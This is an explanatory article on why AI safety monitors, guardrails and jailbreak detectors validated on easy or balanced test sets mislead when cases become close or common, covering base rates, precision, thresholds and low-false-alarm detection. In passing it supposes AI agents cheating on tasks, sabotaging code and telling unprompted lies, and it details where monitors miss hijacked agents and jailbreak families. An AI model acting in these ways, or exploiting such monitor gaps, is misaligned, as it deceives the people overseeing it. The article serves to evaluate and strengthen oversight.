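# Why safety evaluations validated on lopsided cases fail when outcomes become close

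## What makes a safety evaluation lopsided, and what makes outcomes close?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon, sabotaging a coding task or lying to the person it works for. Nobody can read every output by hand, so most evaluations rely on automatic detectors. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads another model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and scores how likely they are to be unsafe. A guardrail is a classifier that blocks or allows prompts and answers according to a content policy. A judge is an AI model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Before relying on any of these, its builders validate it by running it on cases whose true labels they know and counting its mistakes. Those cases are often easy, and a good result on them can be weak evidence of how well the detector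 handles cases where safe and unsafe look alike, or compares two systems that are almost equally safe.

Election polls are a familiar example of the problem. Rakich (2024), in *Which states have the most — and least — accurate polls?*, defines a poll's error as the difference between the margin it showed and the final margin. If a poll overstates the leader's margin by 4 points, a candidate shown 10 points ahead still wins by 6, but one shown 2 points ahead loses by 2.

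Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* counts how often the candidate ahead in a poll went on to win, using polls since 1998. Candidates leading by less than 3 points won 56% of the time. That rose to almost 70% for leads of 3 to 6 points, 86% for leads of 6 to 10 points, and close to 100% in uncompetitive races. The 2023–24 cycle had the smallest average error in the database, 4.5 points compared with a long-run 5.9, but also the lowest share of correct winners, 70% compared with 78%. The error was small partly because there were few primary polls, which tend to err most, and because pollsters were reluctant to publish outliers. The low share of correct winners came mostly from a close presidential race.

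In the 2026 midterms, national House polls missed by a large margin but still predicted the right winner. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that the polls put the Democrats about 9 points ahead, while the party was on course to win by about 14. In the same election, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) found two contests, for Texas governor and a South Carolina Senate seat, where the polling average had the wrong candidate in front. How often polls pick the winner therefore depends on how close the races are as well as how accurate the polls are. A detector's benchmark score likewise depends on how close the benchmark's cases are as well as how accurate the detector is.

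### From a score to a decision

Most detectors produce a score and then turn it into a decision. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guardrail of the same name that gives each prompt a harm probability between 0 and 1 and blocks the prompt if the probability reaches a threshold, set to 0.25 by default. For one family of attacks, which breaks up a harmful request and hides the pieces in a harmless template, the best threshold was 0.03. A threshold that low also risks blocking more innocent prompts.

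An AI agent acts many times in one session, so a monitor must also combine its judgments of those actions into one decision about the session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested a monitor called AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user never set, and a single yes flags the whole session. A judge that grades answers needs a pass mark as its threshold. When a judge compares two answers, the threshold is the point where their scores are equal.

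Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are truly unsafe. The numbers here are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Safe | 90 (false alarms) | 810 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, 890 of 1,000, or 89%.

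That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 90%. Accuracy can therefore hide a useless detector whenever one class is rare. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, instead reports both a miss rate (20% in the table) and a false-alarm rate.

Lowering the threshold moves transcripts from the "not flagged" column to the "flagged" column in both rows, so the monitor catches more unsafe cases but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

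The true-positive and false-positive rates each come from a single row of the table. Precision and accuracy combine rows, so they shift when the number of unsafe cases changes, even if the monitor treats every kind of case as before.

### Lopsided in numbers, lopsided in difficulty

A test can be lopsided because one class is much larger than the other, and in real use the larger class is usually the safe one. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven models and found that at least 93% of the answers were safe even when the prompt was labeled "malicious". *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before a model takes them, uses 8% as a realistic base rate and recalculates precision at that rate.

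Class ratios are often lopsided in deployment but closer to even in test sets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-examined detectors of prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. One of its test sets has 585 clean tool outputs and 432 injected ones, although a deployed detector that screens every output would see far more clean outputs than injected ones. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to measure its effect.

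The other kind of lopsidedness is in difficulty, where the two classes can be so easy to tell apart that almost any method succeeds. Abbasi and colleagues found this in their own near-even pool of 831 attacked sessions and 825 others. A classifier that only weighs which words occur in a session reached an AUROC of 0.999, because the benchmark's generator used a different template for each category. The string "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and in under 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the result, because the templates had left traces in many other words. On a second benchmark the same classifier scored 0.520, about chance.

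This looks like a common fault. Benchmark builders often take safe and unsafe examples from different sources, and a detector can then learn to recognise the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal features, and it identified which malicious-prompt dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the paper's safety classifier, 28% were shortcuts tied to particular datasets, though that share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. Some benchmarks are easy on purpose. *GLiGuard* (2026) scores its guardrail on five prompt benchmarks and describes one of them, SimpleSafetyTests, as a set of unambiguous tests. It also uses XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, so the benchmarks in common use aren't all easy.

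The clearest evidence that equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts don't make a test hard comes from *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for signs of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, in the model's uncertainty. For two of the three models, Llama and Qwen, the best score measures how steadily uncertainty about the next word falls as the model processes the prompt. Every comparison used equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. The score averaged an AUROC of 0.941 on both models when the safe prompts were ordinary, but fell to 0.348 and 0.347 when they resembled harmful ones.

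A result below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The harmless lookalikes usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful prompts, and the class sizes had not changed. Nikolenko and colleagues regard the collapse as a diagnostic, since the safe prompts in typical deployment are routine requests. That is fair for a general chatbot but would be less reassuring for a service whose ordinary users are security researchers or crime novelists.

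### How outcomes become close

Outcomes can become close because unsafe cases grow as common as safe ones. An attacker might flood a service with harmful prompts, or an agent might start cheating on half of a certain type of task. If the unsafe cases and the safe cases each look as they did before, this is only a base-rate shift. The true-positive and false-positive rates at a given threshold stay the same, and the new precision can be calculated from them and the new base rate.

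Cases themselves can also be close, meaning that they fall near the line between safe and unsafe. A safe case that resembles an unsafe one is called a hard negative. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) creates hard negatives for its guardrail by producing harmless "mirrors" for each subcategory of harm, which keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary and change only the intent or the framing. Hard negatives can cause many more false alarms than ordinary safe cases. At one fixed threshold, a detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives.

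Unsafe cases can be subtle too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on a smaller Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. Those figures pool lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told unprompted. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies from the smaller model and 2% of those from the larger one. Medical researchers use the term "spectrum effect" for a change in a test's error rates when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. The old error rates no longer apply to the new mix, so evaluators can't calculate the new rates from them and have to label new cases of the harder kind.

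Outcomes are also close when the systems being compared differ little, as in a poll of a tight race. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 12% of test prompts and another to 10%. A judge that is slightly harsher on the second model's writing style could reverse their order, but the same judge would not change the order if the figures were 40% and 10%.

The ranking of detectors can also reverse in this way. Abbasi and colleagues compared a detector that uses only an agent's general behaviour, such as session length, with one that also counts which tools the agent called. When every tool was familiar from training, the detector that counted tools had an AUROC 0.049 higher. When the researchers masked tool names so that only about half of the tool calls were recognisable, this lead disappeared, and when no tools were recognisable, the simpler detector was ahead by 0.043. A buyer who relied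 on the standard test would have picked the worse detector for a company whose tools were all new.

These conditions can occur together. A model that starts to misbehave often may also misbehave more subtly, and two candidate models may both do this at similar rates. Evaluators still need to measure each condition separately, because correcting for the base rate does not help a detector recognise subtler cases.

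### What a higher base rate does to precision

A monitor built for rare events produces more precise alarms once those events become common, if its error rates stay the same. If the monitor from the table reviews another 1,000 transcripts, 500 of them unsafe, with the same two error rates, it catches 400 unsafe transcripts, misses 100, and raises 50 false alarms among the 500 safe ones. Its precision rises from 47% to 89%, as Bayes' rule requires. The precision of a monitor that flagged transcripts at random would also rise, from 10% to 50%, so higher precision under these conditions doesn't show that a monitor is better.

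The number of missed cases rises from 20 to 100, although the true-positive rate is still 80%. Accuracy falls from 89% to 85% because the monitor is less accurate on unsafe cases than on safe ones, and there are now more unsafe cases.

Stated probabilities also become inaccurate when the share of unsafe cases changes. If a well-calibrated monitor learned its probabilities from data in which 10% of cases were unsafe, a transcript that it rates 30% likely to be unsafe should be rated about 79% once half of all cases are unsafe. Conversely, a guardrail built with a balanced dataset, such as Reflex-Guard, will tend to give harm probabilities that are too high on traffic where harmful prompts are rare.

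Detectors that depend on unsafe cases being rare are the most vulnerable when outcomes become close, such as those that treat anything unusual as suspicious or flag a fixed share of traffic. A monitor that flags only the top 2% of scores will flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts. If 500 are unsafe, it can catch at most 4% of them, even if its ranking is perfect.

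## How does the base rate change what an alarm or a silence means?

When a monitor flags a transcript, the reviewer wants to know how likely it is to be unsafe. Validation measures the true-positive rate, which is the chance that an unsafe transcript gets flagged. This can differ greatly from the chance that a flagged transcript is unsafe. The reviewer needs Bayes' rule and a figure for the base rate to get from one to the other, and to work out how much unsafe material remains among the transcripts the monitor didn't flag.

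### Bayes' rule for alarms and silences

Call the base rate π, the true-positive rate t and the false-positive rate f. Of all transcripts, a share πt is unsafe and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is safe and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Among the unflagged transcripts, a share π(1 − t) of the total is unsafe and a share (1 − π)(1 − f) is safe, so:

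unsafe share of unflagged = π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

A hypothetical monitor with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 screens 100,000 transcripts at each of three base rates.

| Base rate | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Precision | Unsafe share of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 200 | 980 | 65% | 0.2% |
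| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 99% | 9% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the reviewer reads about eleven false alarms for every real one but can almost ignore the unflagged transcripts, since only one in 10,000 is unsafe. At 50%, with the same monitor error rates, almost every alarm is real, but one in eleven unflagged transcripts is unsafe.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of unsafe to safe. An alarm multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 90 for this monitor. A silence multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), or about 0.10. Statisticians call these multipliers likelihood ratios, and they don't depend on the base rate. At 0.1% the odds start at 1 to 999, and an alarm raises them to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. At 50% they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 90 to 1. The alarm is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the odds stay low in the first because they started so low.

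The base rate also determines which error rate is worth improving. When 0.1% of transcripts are unsafe, catching all of them instead of 90% would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When 50% are unsafe, the problem is the unsafe transcripts that go unflagged. Raising the true-positive rate from 90% to 99% would reduce their share of unflagged transcripts from 9% to 1%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would barely change it.

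*PreAct-Bench* applies the same arithmetic to AI monitors. A detector that is right on 90% of unsafe cases and 90% of safe ones has a precision of 44% at the benchmark's base rate of 8%. That 8% is an estimate of how many user queries are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If the rate of misbehaviour were 0.1%, less than 1% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A real detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a precision of 7.6% at a 2% attack rate and a calculated precision of 0.4% at a 0.1% rate.

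A simulation on the blog mathybit shows how this can mislead someone who tracks a detector over time. The simulated detector catches 75% of abnormal events and correctly passes 94% of normal ones. Its precision was 0.93 on a balanced test set, but between 0.33 and 0.41 in three runs where about 5% of events were abnormal. The post treats the balanced figure as the true one and recommends reweighting test data to recover it. This is sensible for checking whether the detector has deteriorated and needs retraining, but a team staffing a review queue at a 5% base rate needs the lower figure, because most of its alarms will be false.

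### The accuracy paradox

At a base rate of 0.1%, plain accuracy again favours a monitor that never flags anything, as it did in the earlier example. The never-flag monitor scores 99.9% and the monitor in the table scores 98.99%. At 2%, the monitor in the table is slightly ahead, with 98.8% against 98%. At 50%, it scores 94.5% and the never-flag monitor scores 50%. Of these three base rates, the monitor in the table is most accurate at 0.1%, the only one where the never-flag monitor scores higher.

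*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early example of this problem. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts and reported success rates above 95%. Overall, 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The data included only 51 tornadoes. Finley had predicted 28 of them and issued 72 false alarms.

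A detector beats the never-flag rule on accuracy only if its precision is above 50%, because each correct flag removes one error and each false alarm adds one. Finley's precision was 28%, so he was less accurate than the never-flag rule. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this comparison a general standard for psychological tests. To be efficient, a test must allow more correct decisions than the base rate alone would.

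That standard is too harsh on a detector of rare disasters. Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado was much more likely after a warning than without one. In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer measure, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Finley scores 0.52 on it, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0. The monitor in the table scores 0.89 at every base rate. This makes Peirce's measure good for comparing detectors, but an operator can't tell from it how many alarms will be false.

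### Where to put the threshold

Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but in AI monitoring they rarely are. A false alarm might waste ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss might let sabotaged code into a product.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out how to choose when the costs differ. Let p be the probability that a transcript is unsafe, given everything the monitor has seen. Let F be the extra cost of flagging a safe transcript rather than passing it, and M the extra cost of passing an unsafe one rather than flagging it. Flagging then has an expected extra cost of (1 − p)F, and passing has one of pM. Flagging is cheaper when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/M. Bayes' rule makes p/(1 − p) equal to the likelihood ratio of the evidence times the starting odds, π/(1 − π), so the rule becomes:

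flag when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] × (F/M)

To justify a flag, the evidence must outweigh the odds of safe to unsafe, multiplied by how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss. It can therefore be right to flag something that is probably safe. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a transcript is then worthwhile whenever the probability that it is unsafe is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Reaching that threshold takes a likelihood ratio of about 50 at a base rate of 0.1%, 2.5 at 2% and 0.05 at 50%. The monitor in the table has a likelihood ratio of 90 for an alarm and 0.10 for a silence. At the two lower base rates, the operator should therefore act on alarms and leave the other transcripts alone. At 50%, a transcript still has a 9% chance of being unsafe after a silence, which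 is above the 4.8% threshold, so an operator who sees only the monitor's yes or no should review every transcript.

An operator who can see the underlying scores can do better by lowering the threshold. How far to lower it depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose that safe and unsafe transcripts have scores on two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one possible threshold catches 90% of unsafe transcripts and flags 1% of safe ones, as before. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a base rate of 0.1% catches 76% of unsafe transcripts and flags 0.2% of safe ones. At a base rate of 50%, the best threshold is lower, catching 99.6% of unsafe transcripts and flagging 17% of safe ones.

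If the operator keeps the strict threshold after the base rate has risen to 50%, the monitor misses about 11,800 unsafe transcripts in every 100,000 and raises about 100 false alarms. With the looser threshold, it would miss about 210 and raise about 8,300 false alarms, and the weighted total of errors would be roughly one-nineteenth as large. Because the strict threshold's precision is 99.7%, a team that watched only precision would think the monitor was working better than ever.

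These costs are assumptions, and the formula ignores how many transcripts people can read. The looser threshold sends 58,000 of every 100,000 transcripts to review. Few teams could read that many, and if half of what an agent does is unsafe, it is probably better to stop running the agent.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

The correction that turned a 30% rating into 79% in the earlier example follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule: divide out the old starting odds and multiply in the new ones. On a logarithmic scale this is an addition. If the monitor learned at base rate π and now works at π′, then:

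new log-odds = old log-odds + log[π′/(1 − π′)] − log[π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a monitor trained on data with 1% unsafe cases gives a transcript a score of 0.5, meaning even odds that it is unsafe. The odds started at 1 to 99, so the evidence in the transcript must have a likelihood ratio of 99. Where half of all transcripts are unsafe, the same evidence turns even odds into 99 to 1, and the score should be 0.99. Conversely, a score of 0.5 from a monitor trained on balanced data should fall to 0.01 where only 1% of transcripts are unsafe.

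The correction moves every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't change the ranking of transcripts or the AUROC. Correcting the scores has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold, so an operator should do only one of them. With corrected scores, the 4.8% cut-off from the cost example is right at any base rate.

The correction can improve decisions. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets where the first class made up from 10% to 90% of cases. Adjusting the outputs to the true shares raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of cases, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. The adjustment made little or no difference near an even split, as expected,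 because the shares were close to those in the training data. The method needs the new base rate, which is often unknown, but Saerens and colleagues also showed how to estimate it from unlabelled data.

All of this assumes, as Elkan states explicitly, that unsafe and safe cases each look as they did before. If misbehaviour becomes common because a new model has learned a way to cheat that is harder to detect, the likelihood ratio of 99 applies to the old kind of cheating, and the formula cannot give the ratio for the new kind.

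The original probabilities also have to be good, and monitors built by prompting a language model may not produce good ones. To get likelihoods from such models, *PreAct-Bench* ran each one several times on the same partial record of an agent's actions and counted how often it predicted an unethical outcome. Most models, including GPT-5.4, gave polarised and overconfident answers, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale. If every run returns "unsafe", the estimated probability is 1, and adjusting for a different base rate cannot change it. A prompted model also has no known training base rate to divide out, so its operator would first have to calibrate it on labelled cases with a known mix of safe and unsafe outcomes.

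Elkan suggests using a balanced training set for a classifier trained from scratch if the eventual base rate is unknown, and correcting the probabilities later. This is a fair defence of the balanced sets common in guardrail training, provided someone makes the correction.

### Base-rate neglect in people

This arithmetic isn't difficult, but people tend to skip it. The classic evidence comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 volunteers that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

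The experimenters didn't need to know how informative each sketch was, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The second group's odds should therefore be (70/30)/(30/70) = 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group gave a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him about 84%. The two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

The volunteers did understand the base rate. When asked about a man with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read about "Dick", whose sketch was written to contain no clue to his profession, both groups ignored the base rate and said 50%.

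Kahneman and Tversky established that people can know a base rate and still largely fail to use it once they have a description to go on. The base rate did have some effect, since the 5-point difference was statistically significant. The experiment also did not test people who deal with the same alarm every day and can learn from experience how often it is wrong. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive bias in language models, cites research in which giving counts of cases (natural frequencies) instead of percentages reduced base-rate neglect in both people and language models. A reviewer who reads "90 of these 1,089 alarms are real" is less likely to misjudge an alarm than one who reads "the monitor catches 90% of unsafe transcripts".

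Language models can make the same mistake, which matters if an operator puts the base rate in a monitor's prompt and trusts the model to account for it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed close to human level on a Bayesian reasoning task, a kind of task on which people often do poorly. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but an operator can avoid relying on the model's reasoning by correcting for the base rate outside the model.

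### Axelsson and the intrusion alarm

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the argument to computer security. The setting is much like AI monitoring, with an automatic detector reading a huge volume of mostly innocent activity and a single person handling its alarms. Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 intrusion-related records in 100,000.

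At that base rate, a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for even 66% of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, that share falls only to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer on duty would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected people to ignore the alarm altogether, citing studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants. In the engineer experiment, people made the opposite error and trusted the evidence too much. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, notes that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

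When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, the detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors of other kinds came close, though it was unclear whether their results would hold up outside the tests. The paper established only that if intrusions are about this rare, the false-positive rate limits how useful a detector can be. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, and the model treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect.

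Axelsson also had to decide what counts as one case, and chose blocks of ten records. Anyone evaluating an AI monitor faces the same choice, because the base rate and the error rates must refer to the same unit. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe actions, and a single flag is enough to flag the whole session. If its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of sessions made up of 100 safe actions, so the 1% rate per action can't be used in a calculation about sessions.

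Axelsson was not concerned about silences, because intrusions are so rare that nearly everything even a poor detector leaves unflagged is innocent. Axelsson noted that the calculation would change if intrusions made up 30% or more of activity, but that an installation with that many would already have a serious problem. That is fair for a computer network, where so many intrusions would be hard to overlook. But an AI agent that has learned to cheat on one type of task could cheat in 30% of its attempts at that task while everything else it did looked normal. About one in every 24 transcripts that the monitor in the table left unflagged on that task would then be unsafe.

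## How much protection is left when a detector must rarely raise false alarms?

Every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, so an operator whose unsafe cases are rare can tolerate only a small false-positive rate. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and nearly all of them are safe. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and at ten minutes each they would fill the working day of 21 reviewers. At 10%, the company would need more than 200 reviewers. The company needs to know how many unsafe sessions the monitor catches at a false-positive rate its reviewers can handle, because a monitor with an AUROC close to 1 can still catch almost none at that rate.

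### What AUROC averages over

AUROC measures ranking, but it is also an average. Lowering the threshold raises the false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the true-positive rate rises with it. AUROC is the average true-positive rate across that range, with every false-positive rate weighted equally. The company can use only false-positive rates up to 1%, which get one-hundredth of the weight. Half the weight goes to false-positive rates above 50%, where reviewers would read more than 50,000 safe sessions a day.

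Two detectors with the same AUROC can offer very different protection when false alarms must be rare. Suppose detector A catches no unsafe cases until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, and catches all of them after that. Detector B scores 90% of unsafe cases above every safe case, but scores the other 10% no differently from safe cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches nothing and B catches about 90% of unsafe cases.

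To measure a detector's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR@1%FPR), an evaluator scores a set of safe cases, sets the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it, and calculates the share of unsafe cases above it. A stable threshold requires many safe cases. With 200, only two lie above a 1% threshold, so replacing a few prompts can move it noticeably. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, even 1,000 safe cases leave only one above the threshold.

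### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of a finished session and flag it for an analyst if the agent seems to have been working for an attacker. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations, whose test sets contained 16% to 86% attacks or anomalies. Besides the failure to vary this share, they found that only four evaluations reported any measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

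The researchers used two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic sessions in five areas, including banking and coding, all generated by one language model. AgentDojo supplied 2,294 compromised and 392 benign runs recorded from five older commercial models. For the main test, the researchers trained detectors on part of AgentDrift and tested them on 831 attacked sessions and 825 sessions without attacks. Before testing, they set each trained detector's threshold at the level that flagged 80% of the attacked training sessions. They then used Bayes' rule and the resulting error rates to calculate what the precision would be if attacks were rare.

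| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Attacked sessions caught | Other sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| Order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

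In 1,000 sessions of which 20 are attacked, the first detector would raise about 203 alerts, and only 15 of them would be real, despite its respectable AUROC of 0.879. The second detector, a small neural network, has much higher precision, but it caught only 68% of attacked sessions at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

Precision depends on the kind of safe session about as much as on the attack rate. The first detector flags hard negatives far more often than ordinary benign sessions. At the same threshold and 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if every safe session were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The 7.6% in the table comes from a test set in which 27% of the safe sessions were hard negatives. An operator whose traffic has a different mix can't calculate the precision to expect unless the evaluation gives a false-positive rate for each kind of safe session.

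New tools also make the thresholds unreliable. Hiding all the tool names raised the first detector's false-positive rate from 19% to 66% and the neural network's from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some names during training largely prevented the network's increase, keeping its rate between 5% and 7%.

The word-frequency detector had learned the templates of AgentDrift's generator and flagged nothing on AgentDojo, although it is the only detector in the table that looks ready for rare attacks. Another detector, which represents each step of a session as a vector that encodes its meaning, fell from an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift to 0.481 on AgentDojo.

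AgentDojo has a similar fault. A word-frequency detector trained on AgentDojo's own sessions reached an AUROC of 0.996, but five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in none of the benign ones. Searching for those strings alone gives an AUROC of 0.998, and an attacker who used different wording would evade the search. High scores on either benchmark may therefore reflect how its builders made the data more than how hijacked agents behave.

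The exception is AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, where every detector trained on AgentDrift was near chance. Its built-in rule caught 90% of compromised sessions but also flagged 17% of benign ones, so if 2% of sessions were attacked, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

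Changing the underlying model to Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut the false-positive rate on AgentDojo to 3.8% and raised precision to 32% (uncertainty range 20% to 59%). This is a big improvement, and a usable monitor for traffic like AgentDojo's may not be far off. On AgentDrift, though, the same monitor flagged 31% of safe sessions. Neither result measures Meta's full product, because the monitor ran without its companion filter and on recorded sessions. Meta had also evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so the better figures may overstate its performance.

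### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

An operator who gets too many false alarms can choose a stricter threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces detection. The study tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal activity, such as its activations or gradients, and a simple baseline that measures how surprising a prompt's wording is. The tests covered four small, older open models and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so the detectors would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

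The researchers set the detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. They then tested the detectors on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of known benign and malicious prompts. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. At a million harmless prompts a day, those rates would produce between 116,000 and 272,000 false alarms instead of the expected 50,000.

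The problem appeared across detectors and in another collection of real conversations, WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model had false alarm rates above 5%. A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but most combinations exceeded the roughly 9% that chance could explain. MTK produced fewer false alarms when its threshold was set with equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts than when it was set with Dolly prompts. Real users' prompts got higher suspicion scores than curated ones, so the excess false alarms came from the kind of prompt used to set the threshold rather than the number.

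Setting the thresholds on real prompts fixed most of this, bringing MTK's false-positive rates back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Some of the protection measured with the Dolly threshold had depended on flagging many more harmless prompts than the operator had agreed to.

The averages also conceal families that got through almost untouched. These are three of MTK's results after recalibration, with the families left unnamed:

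| Chat model | Jailbreak family | AUROC | Share caught at a nominal 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | First | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | First | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | Second | 0.902 | 3.4% |

A family of attacks can rank well and still stay almost entirely under the threshold if its prompts score above about 90% of harmless prompts but below the top 5%. On Llama-2, detection of the first family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the measured false-positive rate was allowed to rise from 5.4% to 7.6%, so part of that failure depended on the exact threshold. On Llama-3, the failure was stable. Eleven of the sixteen combinations of internal detector and chat model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

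With false alarms limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The best result came from a linear classifier on Llama-3, with a mean AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher mean AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks, so choosing between the two by AUROC would have meant picking the less effective detector at this false-alarm limit.

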